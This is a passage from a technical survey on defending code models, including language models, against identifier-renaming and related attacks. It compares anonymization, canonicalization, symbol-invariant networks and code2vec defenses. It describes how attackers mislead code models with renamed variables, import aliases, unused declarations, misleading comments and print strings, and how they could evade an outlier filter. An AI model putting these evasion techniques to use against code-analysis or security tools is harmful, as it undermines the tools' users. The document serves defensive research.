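Ordinary bugs in the normalizer can also break the premise. For *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) wrote a Python normalizer to test whether language models recognize their own code. It removes comments and type annotations and renames local variables, parameters and nested functions to `v0`, `v1` and so on. Their first version missed the parameters of lambda expressions and the names of nested functions, and a later version broke imports inside function bodies. They had to repeat 309 of 4,111 model judgments after the first fix and 58 of 5,396 after the second. Four of their 3,084 programs didn't parse, so the normalizer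 could only strip their comments and docstrings. In a security tool, a fallback like that would let an attacker keep every name by adding a syntax error.

If a tool cuts the program to the model's maximum length before it replaces the names, an attacker can also use very long names to push the important lines out of the input.

A developer can test the premise without running the model, by randomly renaming the identifiers in many programs and checking that each program's anonymized text stays the same, character for character.

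### Text that survives anonymization

The guarantee covers only the names that the anonymizer replaces. The rest of the program still reaches the model, and an attacker can change much of it.

An attacker can't rename an external function such as `print`, but can give it an alias. Shen and colleagues do this in one of their experiments by assigning the function to a new local name and using that name everywhere else. Anonymization then replaces the alias with a placeholder, so the model loses a helpful name wherever the function is used. Import aliases are riskier. Python accepts `import os as numpy`, and an anonymizer that keeps every imported name would pass the false `numpy` on to the model. The anonymizer should replace import aliases as it does other names the programmer chose.

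**Field names.** Someone who controls a class can rename its fields wherever they occur, turning `item.size` into `item.price`. Anonymizers for Python often leave field names unchanged, as Barkhordar and Thapa's normalizer does. They can also miss keyword arguments. In the call `price_drop(old=80, new=60)`, `old` and `new` are parameter names, which the anonymizer has to link to the function's declaration before it can replace them.

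**Strings.** Ramakrishnan and colleagues give an example in which code2seq, a successor of code2vec, correctly named a Java method `indexOfTarget`. After they added two statements that print "Begin search" and "Found", the model predicted `search` instead. Replacing variable names would not have prevented this.

**Comments.** An anonymizer can delete comments, but they can do a lot of harm if it doesn't. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 language models, none newer than early 2025, predict what short Python programs return. Replacing the names with placeholders lowered accuracy by 4.56 percentage points on average. Adding misleading comments lowered it by 13.47 points, and adding misleading messages in `print` statements lowered it by 13.28. The effect varied a lot between models. On the more realistic of the two sets of programs, misleading comments lowered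 accuracy by 34 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

**Names used through reflection.** Some programs look up their own variables by name while they run:

```python
def with_tax(price, rate):
    return price * (1 + locals()["rate"])
```

Renaming only the parameter would crash this function. But an attacker can change both the parameter and the string to `discount`, and the function works as before. An anonymizer that keeps strings then outputs `locals()["discount"]`. One that replaces every string with `STR` hides the word, but it also gives the same output for a faulty function that looks up `"price"` instead, so it is not complete.

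*CodeSentinel* (2026), a defense against malicious instructions and misleading cues hidden in code, handles several of these channels together. In its stricter mode, it can remove comments, replace strings with neutral ones and rename identifiers consistently within their scopes. However, it edits only the parts of the code it flags as suspicious. Its F1 score for finding manipulated parts averages 0.80 over six kinds of attack, so it misses some of those parts. A canonicalizer avoids this problem for names because it replaces every name.

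Even thorough normalization leaves plenty of information in the code. After Barkhordar and Thapa normalized the programs, the language models mostly could no longer identify which model had written each one, but a simple classifier trained to do this still scored well above chance on most pairs of models.

### An unused variable shifts the numbers

An attacker can also add code. Yefet and colleagues declared an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` at the end of the Java method that sorts an array, and code2vec's prediction changed from `sort` to `escape`. Anonymization removes the suggestive name but leaves the declaration in place. With numbering by first appearance, the declaration can also affect the rest of the program. Here is the anonymized `price_drop` after an attacker has put `unused = 0` at the top of the body:

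```python
def FUN1(VAR1, VAR2):
    VAR3 = 0
    VAR4 = VAR1 - VAR2
    if VAR4 < 0:
        VAR4 = 0
    print("drop:", VAR4)
    return VAR4
```

The variable `drop` has changed from `VAR3` to `VAR4` in all five places. If the attacker puts the line above the function instead, the two parameters also get new numbers, and nine placeholders change. Fifty-seven unused variables at the top of the body would turn `drop` into `VAR60`, a placeholder that rarely appears in the training data.

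This doesn't contradict the proof, because adding a line isn't a renaming. But a defense against one attack can make another stronger, since a single added line now changes tokens throughout the program. `UNK` doesn't have this weakness, because the added line leaves the other tokens unchanged. If variables are numbered by frequency, one that occurs only once gets a high number and so changes few of the others, but the attacker can make the unused variable occur more often.

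Deleting unused variables first works for `unused = 0`, which nothing reads, but the attacker can respond by reading the variable inside an `if` whose condition is never true. Yefet and colleagues note that no method can detect all such unreachable code. *CodeSentinel* deletes a block only after an analysis has established that the program can't reach it, which is safe but leaves the harder cases in.

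### Why other rewrites are harder to undo

Renaming is unusually easy to undo because it changes only the names and leaves the rest of the program in place. The anonymizer can number the bindings from top to bottom without analyzing what the program does.

If the attacker can also reorder definitions, numbering names by first appearance no longer works, because the attacker controls that order. *Algorithms for Extended Alpha-Equivalence and Complexity* (Schmidt-Schauß, Rau and Sabel, 2013) covers this case for small functional languages in which a block of definitions can come in any order. It shows that deciding whether two programs differ only in their names and the order of their definitions is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. No polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism was known.

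The proof turns a network into a program. Each point becomes a variable, and each line becomes another variable whose definition mentions the two points it joins. Since names and order don't count, two such programs match exactly when the two networks do. The comparison is hard only because the program's result doesn't use any of these variables. Once the unused definitions are removed, an algorithm can start from the result and visit each definition when it is first needed. The attacker can't influence this order, and the comparison takes time proportional to $n \log n$.

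Plagiarism detectors face the same problem, because students reorder statements and add useless code to copied programs. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a defense that builds a graph of the dependencies between parts of a program, removes the dead code and puts the rest into a standard order. Pei and colleagues instead design the network so that its output provably can't change when someone reorders independent statements, but their proof doesn't cover renaming.

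If the attacker may rewrite the program in any way that preserves its behavior, a canonical form still exists in principle, but no algorithm can compute it for every program. Consider these two functions, where `p` is any program that has no other effects:

```python
def first():
    p()
    return 0

def second():
    return 0
```

The two functions are equivalent if and only if `p` eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm gave two programs the same text if and only if they were equivalent. We could then decide whether `p` stops by putting both functions into this canonical form and comparing the results. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

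Training on attacked programs is still useful against changes that have no practical canonical form. In one of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' Java experiments, an attacker could lower the F1 score of a normally trained model by 32 points, but could lower the score of a model trained on transformed programs by only 4. This training doesn't guarantee robustness, but it can help against added code and other rewrites that renumbering variables doesn't address.

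### Invariant and wrong

Invariance to renaming guarantees that a model gives the same answer for every renamed version of a program, but that answer can be wrong. For example, a model that labels every function "safe" resists all renaming attacks, yet it misses every unsafe function.

A model can also be invariant to changes that should alter its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this with images of handwritten digits. They tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test images correctly, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. On the images they had altered by hand, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it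 kept giving the original digit's label.

Replacing all variables with `UNK` has the same flaw. An attacker can introduce a bug by swapping two variables, and the model's prediction is certain not to change. A complete canonicalization can't fail this way when the right answer depends only on what the program does, but sometimes the right answer depends on the names. A tool that warns about misleading names should accept a function called `count_outliers` and flag the same function called `find_longest`, but canonicalization makes the two versions identical, so the tool must be wrong about one of them.

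Whether the guarantee is worth having therefore depends on the model's accuracy on anonymized code. For a canonicalized model, this equals its accuracy under the worst renaming. For other models, accuracy under the worst renaming is at most the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the robustness to whichever attack has been tried. In clone detection, for example, the ALERT attack lowers CodeBERT's accuracy from about 97% to about 70%. An anonymized clone detector would need more than about 70% accuracy to beat CodeBERT under that attack, and more than about 97% to beat it without an attack.

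## Networks built to treat all names alike

Numbered placeholders remove the programmer's names, but an ordinary transformer still learns a separate vector for each number. What it learns about `VAR1` may not carry over to `VAR7`, and rare placeholders such as `VAR60` get little training. An attacker can exploit this by adding an unused variable, which shifts the numbers of the others.

An experiment with logical formulas shows how badly a network can fail to treat names as interchangeable. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2025) trained transformers on linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for facts that change over time. The formula `a & Xb` means that `a` is true now and `b` is true at the next step. Given a formula, the network has to write a trace, a sequence of steps that makes the formula true, such as "`a`,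 then `b`, then anything".

An ordinary transformer solved 98.23% of the test formulas. Işık and colleagues then renamed the letters in the training data so that they always first appeared in the same order in the answer. A transformer trained on this version solved only 34.13%, although the renaming had left the logic of every formula unchanged. The network clearly hadn't learned that the letters are interchangeable. A canonicalizer would avoid this drop because it would number the test formulas by the same rule as the training formulas.

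The alternative is to build that fact into the network.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let $g$ be a permutation of the names, meaning a rule that exchanges them among themselves, and write $g\cdot x$ for the program $x$ after the exchange. A network $f$ can respond to this in two orderly ways:

$$\text{invariance: } f(g\cdot x)=f(x)\qquad\qquad \text{equivariance: } f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

Suppose $g$ swaps `a` and `b`, and $x$ is the expression `a - b`, so that $g\cdot x$ is `b - a`. A network that counts the variables in the expression should be invariant, because the answer is two in both cases. A network that identifies the variable being subtracted should be equivariant, so that swapping the names in the input also swaps them in the answer, which changes from `b` to `a`.

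Vulnerability detection needs invariance because its output is a label, while variable misuse and program repair need equivariance because their output contains names. A repair tool that canonicalizes its input achieves equivariance by using its map to restore the original names.

Someone still has to decide which names can be permuted. According to *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), in many languages swapping identifiers may be safe only when done across the whole program, including the standard library. A network for code would therefore need the same scope lookup as an anonymizer to keep external names such as `print` fixed.

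### A shared vector with a random part

Işık and colleagues give each interchangeable name a vector in two parts. All the names share the first part, which the network learns. The second part is random and serves only to tell the names apart. With a random part of three numbers, the vectors might look like this:

| Token | Learned part | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | shared by all names | (+1, −1, +1) |
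| `b` | shared by all names | (−1, −1, +1) |
| `&` | its own | (0, 0, 0) |

The training program draws a new random part for each name's vector every time it runs the network, so the network can't learn to rely on particular values. What it learns about `a` therefore applies to `b` too, and a new name needs only a new random part. Five numbers that are each +1 or −1 give enough combinations for 32 names. The network chooses its output by comparing its final internal vector with every token's vector, so it can write names that never occurred in training.

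Işık and colleagues scale the two parts to length 1 before joining them so that both carry equal weight. Without this step, the share of LTL formulas solved fell from 90.76% to 29.53%.

Swapping `a` and `b` has the same effect as swapping their random parts. Both parts come from the same distribution, so the invariance is statistical: neither name has an advantage on average, but any single draw can favor one of them. For one model that copied strings of letters, the average number of errors per string ranged from 0.25 to 0.55 over ten draws.

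To measure how much the names still matter, Işık and colleagues introduced alpha-covariance. They take one formula, rename it in many ways, run the network on every version, and undo the renaming in each answer. An equivariant network would then have given the same answer every time. If $P$ is the set of renamed versions and $U$ the set of different answers that remain, then

$$\text{alpha-covariance} = 1-\frac{|U|-1}{|P|-1}$$

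A formula with three letters from an alphabet of five has 60 versions. If the network gives three different answers across these versions, its alpha-covariance is 1 − 2/59, or about 97%. The measure is 100% if all the answers agree and 0% if they all differ.

Equivariance is a form of consistency, and a network can lack it and still give correct answers. For example, the formula "`a` or `b`" is true if either letter is true. A network that always picks the letter that comes first in the alphabet is always right, but it answers "`a`" to both "`a` or `b`" and "`b` or `a`". It isn't equivariant, because swapping the names in the formula should also swap the answer.

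A network with high alpha-covariance can also vary a fair amount in its answers. After training on the renamed data, the network with random parts solved 95.94% of the LTL test formulas, and its alpha-covariance on formulas with five letters was 98.29%. Each of these formulas has 120 versions, so that score means the network gave about three different answers per formula on average. On a harder test with ten letters, where Işık and colleagues tried 120 random renamings of each formula, alpha-covariance was 28.34%, or about 86 different answers per formula. Many of those answers may have been correct, since a formula can have many valid traces, but an attacker could search through them for a wrong one.

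Işık and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, training an ordinary transformer while shuffling the letters at random at every step. It solved 97.96% of the LTL formulas and had an alpha-covariance of 98.86%, both slightly higher than with the special vectors. The special vectors did better when the test formulas had more letters than the training formulas.

The method adds little computing time. Training took 13% longer on the LTL task, and preparing the random vectors takes 0.0003 seconds at the start of a session. However, the network has to be trained from scratch. All the tests used logical formulas or strings to copy, and none used source code.

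### One copy of the input for each name

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, replaced the statistical guarantee with an exact one. Their Symbol-Invariant Transformer has no separate vectors for names at all, random or learned. It makes one copy of the input for each name, called a stream, and marks only that name in it. They tested it on logic, but the idea is easy to see with the subtraction from `price_drop`, `drop = old - new`:

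```text
stream for drop:    THIS  = OTHER - OTHER
stream for old:     OTHER = THIS  - OTHER
stream for new:     OTHER = OTHER - THIS
```

The network learns one vector for `THIS` and one for `OTHER`, and these two serve for any number of names. A single stream loses information, just as `UNK` does. The stream for `drop` would look the same if the line were `drop = old - old`. The streams therefore have to exchange information, and each layer of the part that reads the input does this in three steps:

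1. Each stream goes through ordinary self-attention on its own. (Attention updates the vector at each position with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions.) All streams use the same weights.
2. The network merges the streams into one by averaging them position by position. Where a name stands, it uses the vector from that name's own stream instead of the average. Each stream then attends to the merged version.
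3. Each stream goes through an ordinary feed-forward network, again with shared weights.

The part that writes the answer works much the same way, except that each of its streams also attends to the input stream for the same name. At the end, the network scores every possible next token. The score for a fixed token such as `&` is the average over all streams, and the score for a name comes from that name's stream.

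The proof follows the streams through these steps. Renaming changes nothing inside a stream, because `THIS` and `OTHER` stay where they were. It changes only which name each stream belongs to, so it permutes the streams. Let $\pi$ be this permutation, $H$ the stack of streams, and $A$ the record of where each name stands. If $T$ is a step that handles each stream separately and $G$ is the merging step, then

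$$T(\pi H)=\pi\,T(H)\qquad\qquad G(\pi H,\pi A)=G(H,A)$$

The first equation holds because all streams share their weights. The second holds because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and because each name's own vector goes back to the same position as before. After the last layer, the fixed tokens therefore have the same scores as before, and the scores of the names have moved with the names. With two names, the score that belonged to `a` now belongs to `b`, and the other way round. The network writes the renamed version of its earlier token, and the same argument then applies to the next one. For the whole network $M$,

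$$M(g\cdot x)=g\cdot M(x)$$

Işık and Li call this property invariance, though in the terms used above it is equivariance. It is exact except for rounding, since adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Canonicalization avoids these rounding differences because the network receives identical text.

For code, the theorem has the same gap as DeepFix's placeholders. It covers permutations of tokens, so it doesn't apply when two variables share a name and an attacker renames only one of them. A tool would first have to give every binding a unique name.

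The results below confirm the theorem on both logic tasks. In the second task, the network has to find true and false values that satisfy a propositional logic formula. All four networks trained on data with a fixed order of letters. The alpha-covariance values are for formulas with five letters.

| Network | LTL: solved | LTL: alpha-covariance | Propositional logic: solved | Propositional logic: alpha-covariance |
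|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 34.13% | 40.91% | 41.57% | 10.65% |
| The same, with letters shuffled in training | 97.96% | 98.86% | 93.85% | 93.23% |
| Shared and random vector parts | 95.94% | 98.29% | 93.25% | 92.98% |
| Symbol-Invariant Transformer | 98.24% | 100% | 98.03% | 100% |

The guarantee didn't reduce accuracy here. On propositional logic, the Symbol-Invariant Transformer even did better than an ordinary transformer trained on the original data, which solved 95.62% of the formulas. With 80,000 training formulas instead of 800,000, it also did better, solving 70.43% of the propositional formulas compared with 63.26% for the ordinary transformer.

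A model can be highly accurate but inconsistent when names change. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model since superseded, solved 99.73% of the propositional formulas, but its alpha-covariance with five letters was 1.03%, so it gave a different answer to nearly every renamed version. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Işık and Li turned off the model's reasoning when they measured consistency.

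They also tested formulas with up to ten letters after training on at most five. The new network solved 95.05% of the propositional formulas and 90.47% of the LTL formulas. Without the merging step, the propositional figure fell to 72.35%, which fits the idea that single streams lose the relations between names. The merging step mattered less for LTL, where the hard part is reasoning about time.

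**Time and memory.** Ordinary attention takes time proportional to $L^2$ for an input of length $L$, and using $S$ streams raises this to $SL^2$. For the logic tasks the increase was tolerable, with the average time per formula rising from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds as the number of letters grew to ten. Memory use on LTL rose from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes between five and ten letters, while an ordinary transformer's barely changed. A source file can have hundreds of variables, and Işık and Li consider the time and memory needed at that size prohibitive. Dropping some streams would help, provided the choice of streams doesn't depend on the names.

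The network also can't produce a new name, because it can only score names that have a stream. This doesn't matter in logic, where the answer uses only letters from the formula. But the network couldn't make a program repair that needs a new variable unless the designers reserved spare streams.

Converting an existing transformer avoids training a new one from scratch. Işık and Li used a trained network's vectors for `a` and `b` as `THIS` and `OTHER`, copied all the other weights, and trained it a little further. After one pass through the training data, the converted network solved 85.91% of the test LTL formulas with up to ten letters, slightly more than the same design trained from scratch. Avoiding new weights requires leaving out the merging step, so the converted network reached just 70.11% on propositional logic. The networks in these experiments had about three million weights, and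 nobody has shown that the conversion works for a large language model.

An earlier design, *Renamer* by Ankner, Renda and Carbin, comes closer to code. It is a transformer that is invariant to variable renaming, and on a task that simulates a computer's processor, its error was between 24.79% and 52.8% lower than an ordinary transformer's. This is encouraging for tasks where names carry no information, but summarizing a function is very different from simulating a processor because names are often the best clue.

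### SymC and the order of statements

Pei and colleagues designed the network SymC to ignore the order of independent statements. Its proof resembles the one for the Symbol-Invariant Transformer but doesn't cover renaming.

The network receives a program together with its dependence graph, in which an arrow from one statement to another means that the second has to come after the first. There is an arrow if the second statement reads what the first one wrote, overwrites it, or overwrites something the first one read. There is also an arrow if the first statement controls whether the second one runs. In this program, both of the first two lines have an arrow to the third:

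```python
x = 2
y = 4
z = x + y
```

Swapping the first two lines leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged. Such a rearrangement is called an automorphism of the graph, and it is the kind of change that Pei and colleagues' theorem covers. Their cautious analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent and, for Java, rules out moving statements between blocks of code, so the guarantee excludes some harmless reorderings.

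Self-attention on its own ignores order altogether, unless the designer adds information about position. That would be too much invariance, because `x = 2; x = 4` and `x = 4; x = 2` leave `x` with different values. SymC therefore adds a matrix $d$ of distances in the dependence graph to the attention scores. If the columns of $e$ are the vectors of the program's parts, the layer computes

$$A(e) = W_v e\; s\big((W_k e)^{\top} W_q e + d\big)$$

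where the matrices $W$ contain learned weights and $s$ turns scores into proportions. For any two statements, $d$ records the longest path to each of them from their nearest common ancestor in the graph. In `x = 2; x = 4`, that ancestor is the first statement itself, so the distances are 0 and 1, and the network can tell which comes first. Position numbers restart in every statement, so they don't give away where in the program a statement stands.

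Now let $p$ be the matrix that reorders the columns according to an automorphism. Reordering leaves the graph's distances as they were, so $p^{\top} d\,p = d$, and since $p\,p^{\top}$ is the identity,

$$A(ep)=W_v e\,p\,p^{\top} s\big((W_k e)^{\top} W_q e + d\big)\,p = A(e)\,p$$

The layer is equivariant because reordering its input columns reorders its output columns in the same way and changes nothing else. Averaging the columns after the last layer removes the order and makes the prediction invariant. It is better to leave this step until the end, because accuracy fell considerably when Pei and colleagues made earlier layers invariant.

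The proof only reorders the columns of $e$, whereas renaming `x` to `total` changes their contents, because SymC still looks up each name in a vocabulary. On Java method naming, renaming variables lowered SymC's F1 from 0.389 to 0.375. CodeLlama's F1 fell further, from 0.461 to 0.426, but remained higher than SymC's. Pei and colleagues also used adversarial programs that combined renaming with other changes, such as added dead code. These changed 26% of SymC's predictions and 51% of GraphCodeBERT's. The programs were designed to fool a different network, so a direct attack on SymC would probably change more of its predictions.

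SymC's F1 for method naming was 36.3% both before and after the Java code was reordered. Before reordering, CodeLlama scored 31.7% and GPT-4 scored 30.3%. SymC also scored 68.8% on detecting faulty methods, slightly ahead of the best pre-trained model at 67.1%. In one test, reordering did change 0.1% of SymC's predictions, which Pei and colleagues attributed to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic.

SymC's largest gains came on compiled programs. In predicting which region of memory an instruction uses, it had an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.57 for PalmTree, a model pre-trained on machine code. The most direct evidence that the symmetry itself helps comes from the same task, where Pei and colleagues compared SymC with versions that differed only in the matrix $d$. SymC did 14.5% better than a version that ignored order completely and 36.4% better than one with ordinary positions. But these compiled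 programs had already lost their variable names, so the results don't test the effect of renaming.

SymC needs a dependence graph for every program it processes, which adds some computation, but it trained much faster than a version of PalmTree. SymC reached an F1 of 0.5 on the memory task after 0.07 hours on a graphics processor, while the PalmTree version took about 90 hours, most of it for general pre-training.

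Pei and colleagues suggest that the same theory could cover renaming, which permutes the vocabulary just as reordering permutes the statements. The theory can't cover the deletion of unused code in the same way, because it requires every change to have an inverse, and once an unused variable is deleted, nothing in the program shows what it was.

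## Erasing names from a trained model compared with training without them

A developer can put an anonymizer in front of an existing model, which takes little computing time, or also anonymize the training data and train a new model, which takes far more. Both methods stop renaming attacks, but the resulting models can differ a lot in accuracy. Yefet and colleagues, who built the DAMP attack, were the first to measure this difference directly. They used code2vec on the method-naming task and compared both kinds of anonymization with four other defenses.

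### Six defenses for code2vec

code2vec breaks a Java method into at most 200 paths through its syntax tree. Each path runs from one word or value in the code to another, and the network looks up a vector for the path and one for each end. The statement `x = 7` gives a path with `x` at one end and `7` at the other. Replacing variables with `UNK` hides the `x` but leaves the path and the `7`. It also leaves the names of any methods the code calls.

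These are the results for the undefended model and the main defenses. The F1 column shows how good the predicted names are without an attack. The undefended model scores 100 because the test set contains only methods it named correctly.

| Defense | New training needed | F1 without an attack | Robustness to untargeted renaming | Robustness to targeted renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 100 | 6.00% | 51.52% |
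| `UNK` at test time only | no | 79.98 | 100% | 100% |
| `UNK` in training and at test time | yes | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | no | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.49% |
| Adversarial training | yes | 94.98 | 68.80% | 94.48% |

Erasing the names from the finished model lowered F1 by 20 points. Training without names lowered it by about half as much, and both approaches were perfectly robust to renaming.

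**Outlier detection** erases at most one name per method. It relies on the idea that a name chosen by an attacker will usually fit badly with the rest of the code, as `ttypes` does in a method that sorts an array. For each variable $z$, the filter measures how far the name's vector lies from roughly the average of the others:

$$d(z)=\left\lVert \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S,\;v\neq z}\mathrm{vec}(v)-\mathrm{vec}(z)\right\rVert_2$$

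Here $S$ contains all the names and literal values in the method. The filter takes the variable with the largest distance and replaces it with `UNK` if that distance exceeds a threshold, which Yefet and colleagues set at 2.7 after trying different values on separate data. Lowering the threshold erases more names and brings the results close to those from using `UNK` everywhere, while raising it leaves the model as accurate and as easy to fool as it was without the filter. When there is no attack, the filter lowers F1 by about two points because programmers sometimes choose odd names too.

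Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see the model but not the filter. An attacker who knew about the outlier detection filter could compute the same distances and discard every candidate name that exceeds the threshold, so the 74.35% may be much too optimistic if the filter became public. The two `UNK` defenses don't depend on the attacker being unaware of them.

**Adversarial training** keeps the names. For every training example, Yefet and colleagues added the loss on a renamed version, which they made with a single step of the untargeted attack. This made training about three times slower. The final test used a stronger attack, which took up to two steps and tried the two most promising names at each. This may be one reason it still succeeded on almost a third of the methods. They also tried a shorter version, in which they trained an already trained network for one more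 pass through the training data, using only attacked programs. It did worse than full adversarial training on both F1 and robustness.

**Smaller vocabularies** barely helped. Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec with only the 100,000, 50,000 or 10,000 most frequent names and replaced the rest with `UNK`. They hoped that frequent names would be harder to exploit because their vectors get more training. With 100,000 names, the model had an F1 of 98.99 and was about as easy to fool as before. With 10,000 names, F1 fell and robustness to untargeted renaming was still only 6.56%, so an attacker evidently doesn't need rare names. The attack in their published code uses a vocabulary of 100,000 names, so cutting the model's vocabulary to that size probably removed few of the attacker's candidates.

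Which defense is best depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a successful attack reduces the score on a method to zero. If an attacker renames a variable in a share $p$ of the inputs, outlier detection scores about $97.92\,(1-0.2565p)$, while the model trained without names always scores 90.40. The two are equal when $p$ is about 30%. The same calculation gives a break-even share of about 15% for adversarial training and 10% for no defense. Erasing names would therefore be a poor choice for an autocomplete tool that nobody attacks, but it could suit a malware detector, which may face an attack in a large share of the cases that matter.

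### Information loss and distribution shift

The two `UNK` experiments make it possible to divide an accuracy drop into two parts. Write $A_{oo}$ for the accuracy of a model trained and tested on original code, $A_{oa}$ for the accuracy of the same model on anonymized code, and $A_{aa}$ for the accuracy of a model trained and tested on anonymized code. Any other score, such as F1 or MRR, can take the place of accuracy. Then

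$$A_{oo}-A_{oa}=\underbrace{(A_{oo}-A_{aa})}_{\text{information loss}}+\underbrace{(A_{aa}-A_{oa})}_{\text{distribution shift}}$$

Information loss is the part of the drop that remains after retraining without names, because the names held useful information that the model can't get from the rest of the code. Retraining recovers the rest of the drop, called distribution shift, which occurs because the original model learned to use names and was trained on little or no code without them. For code2vec, the drop of 20.02 points consists of 9.60 points of information loss and 10.42 points of distribution shift.

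The argument for retraining also applies outside code. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the input in photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of an image classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5% on the altered ones, but a classifier trained on altered photographs reached 63.53%. Information loss therefore accounted for only about 13 of the 76 points, and distribution shift accounted for the other 63.

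There is no way to tell how large each part is without retraining. In an early example, *code2vec* (2018) hid the words and values at both ends of every path in the test data, and F1 fell from 58.4 to 12.3. It hid much more than variable names, including literals and keywords, and it didn't retrain the network. The result shows that this network needed those words, but not how well a network trained without them could do.

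The same uncertainty affects many recent figures for large language models, because training one from scratch on anonymized code would be very expensive. For example, Işık and Li cite a 2026 finding by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska that performance on coding tasks falls by up to 70% after changes that preserve behavior, including renaming. Such a drop can contain both parts, and renaming may account for only a small share of it.

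Information loss in this sense can also be smaller than the amount of information in the names. If a variable called `count` goes up by one in each pass through a loop, the name and the loop convey much the same thing, and a retrained network can learn to use the loop instead. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness of retraining when the goal is to explain an existing model. The new model may use clues that the old one ignored, in which case the measured drop understates how much the old one relied on what was removed. This matters less to someone choosing a defense, who cares about the retrained model's accuracy.

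The choice of placeholder also affects the result. `UNK` gives every variable the same name, so part of the 9.60 points could come from variables becoming indistinguishable.

### A test set chosen by the original model

Because the test set contains only methods that the original model named correctly, a retrained model can score lower than the original but not higher. Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 methods right, and a retrained one gets 57 right, including 50 of those 60. The true loss is 3 methods in 100, but the test set contains only the 60 methods, and the retrained model gets 10 of them wrong, so it appears to lose 17%.

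The model with 100,000 names kept most of the useful names and lost 1.01 points, which gives a rough idea of how much retraining alone lowers the score on such a test set. But a model trained without any variable names differs much more from the original, so it probably gets more of the excluded methods right, and the filter leaves those methods out of its score.

Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020) ran a better check in *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*. They trained code2vec on about 13.7 million Java methods after replacing each variable name with a random string such as `FDGHSXJF`. These strings aren't in code2vec's vocabulary, so the network turns them into `UNK`, which makes the experiment very similar to the one by Yefet and colleagues. The important difference is that Compton and colleagues did not restrict the test set to methods the original model got right.

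| | Yefet and colleagues | Compton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with original names throughout | 100 | 43.3 |
| F1 with names hidden at test time only | 79.98 | 34.3 |
| F1 with names hidden in training too | 90.40 | 38.6 |
| Information loss | 9.60 | 4.7 |
| Distribution shift | 10.42 | 4.3 |
| Information loss relative to original F1 | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Distribution shift relative to original F1 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

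In both experiments, hiding the names from a trained network lowers its F1 by about a fifth, and training without them recovers about half of the loss. The filter therefore doesn't seem to have distorted the first result much, although the results may agree partly by luck. Compton and colleagues also replaced field names, which should increase the loss. Their tool couldn't process some files, so the network trained without names had about a tenth less training data. That made little difference, since a network trained on the smaller dataset with its names intact scored 43.1.

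Some of the loss is unavoidable in this task. Many Java methods only return a field, and without the field's name, nobody can tell whether such a method is called `getName` or `getAddress`. Both experiments leave in a lot of helpful text, such as the names of called methods, so they don't show what would happen if every identifier were removed.

### Why added declarations had no effect

Yefet and colleagues also tested an attack that adds an unused variable. Both `UNK` defenses were 100% robust to it, even though the declaration stays in the code and adds new paths to the network's input.

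The published code at least partly explains the 100% figure. Yefet and colleagues run this attack on a separate test file whose methods already contain an unused variable declaration, and the attack searches only for a name for that variable. The figure therefore means that no choice of name can change the prediction. Adding the declaration could still change some predictions.

The original attack probably worked mainly because of the variable's name. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict `sort` with 100% confidence, both for a method that reverses an array and for one that looks up an element's position. A single declaration without a suggestive name is likely to have much less effect. But an attacker could add 20 of them, or vary their types, and since code2vec uses at most 200 paths per method, the new paths might displace informative ones. The experiment didn't test this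 because it used only one declaration per method.

### Using the network for other tasks

Compton and colleagues were mainly interested in the vectors that code2vec computes when it predicts method names. It produces one vector for each method, which other programs can use as a summary of the code. The researchers suspected that these vectors relied too heavily on identifier names. In one of their examples, code2vec recognizes a method that computes factorials, but when the parameter `n` is renamed `total`, it predicts `getTotal` with 84% confidence. In another, misspelling `done` as `don` makes it predict `createMessage`.

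They compared vectors from three networks: one trained on the original names, one on random strings, and one on placeholders that give a variable's role, type and number, such as `param_string_1`. For each Java file, they combined the vectors of all its methods and gave the result to a simple linear classifier. The scores below are kappa values, which measure accuracy relative to guessing, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

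| Task for the classifier | Original names | Role, type and number | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-processing code or web code | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
| Category of algorithm | 0.699 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Duplicate files | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.926 |
| Duplicate functions | 0.645 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| Files with at least one bug | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.285 |
| Type of malware | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.449 |
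| Author of the code | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.200 |

The network trained on random strings was worse at naming methods, but its vectors were more useful for four of the seven tasks and about equally useful for malware. The clearest gain was in recognizing the category of an algorithm, such as sorting or searching, which depends on what the code does, and the clearest loss was in identifying the author, since programmers choose names differently. The information loss, as defined above, is therefore negative for algorithm categories. Training on names apparently led the network to rely on them at the expense of structure, which made its vectors less useful for recognizing those categories.

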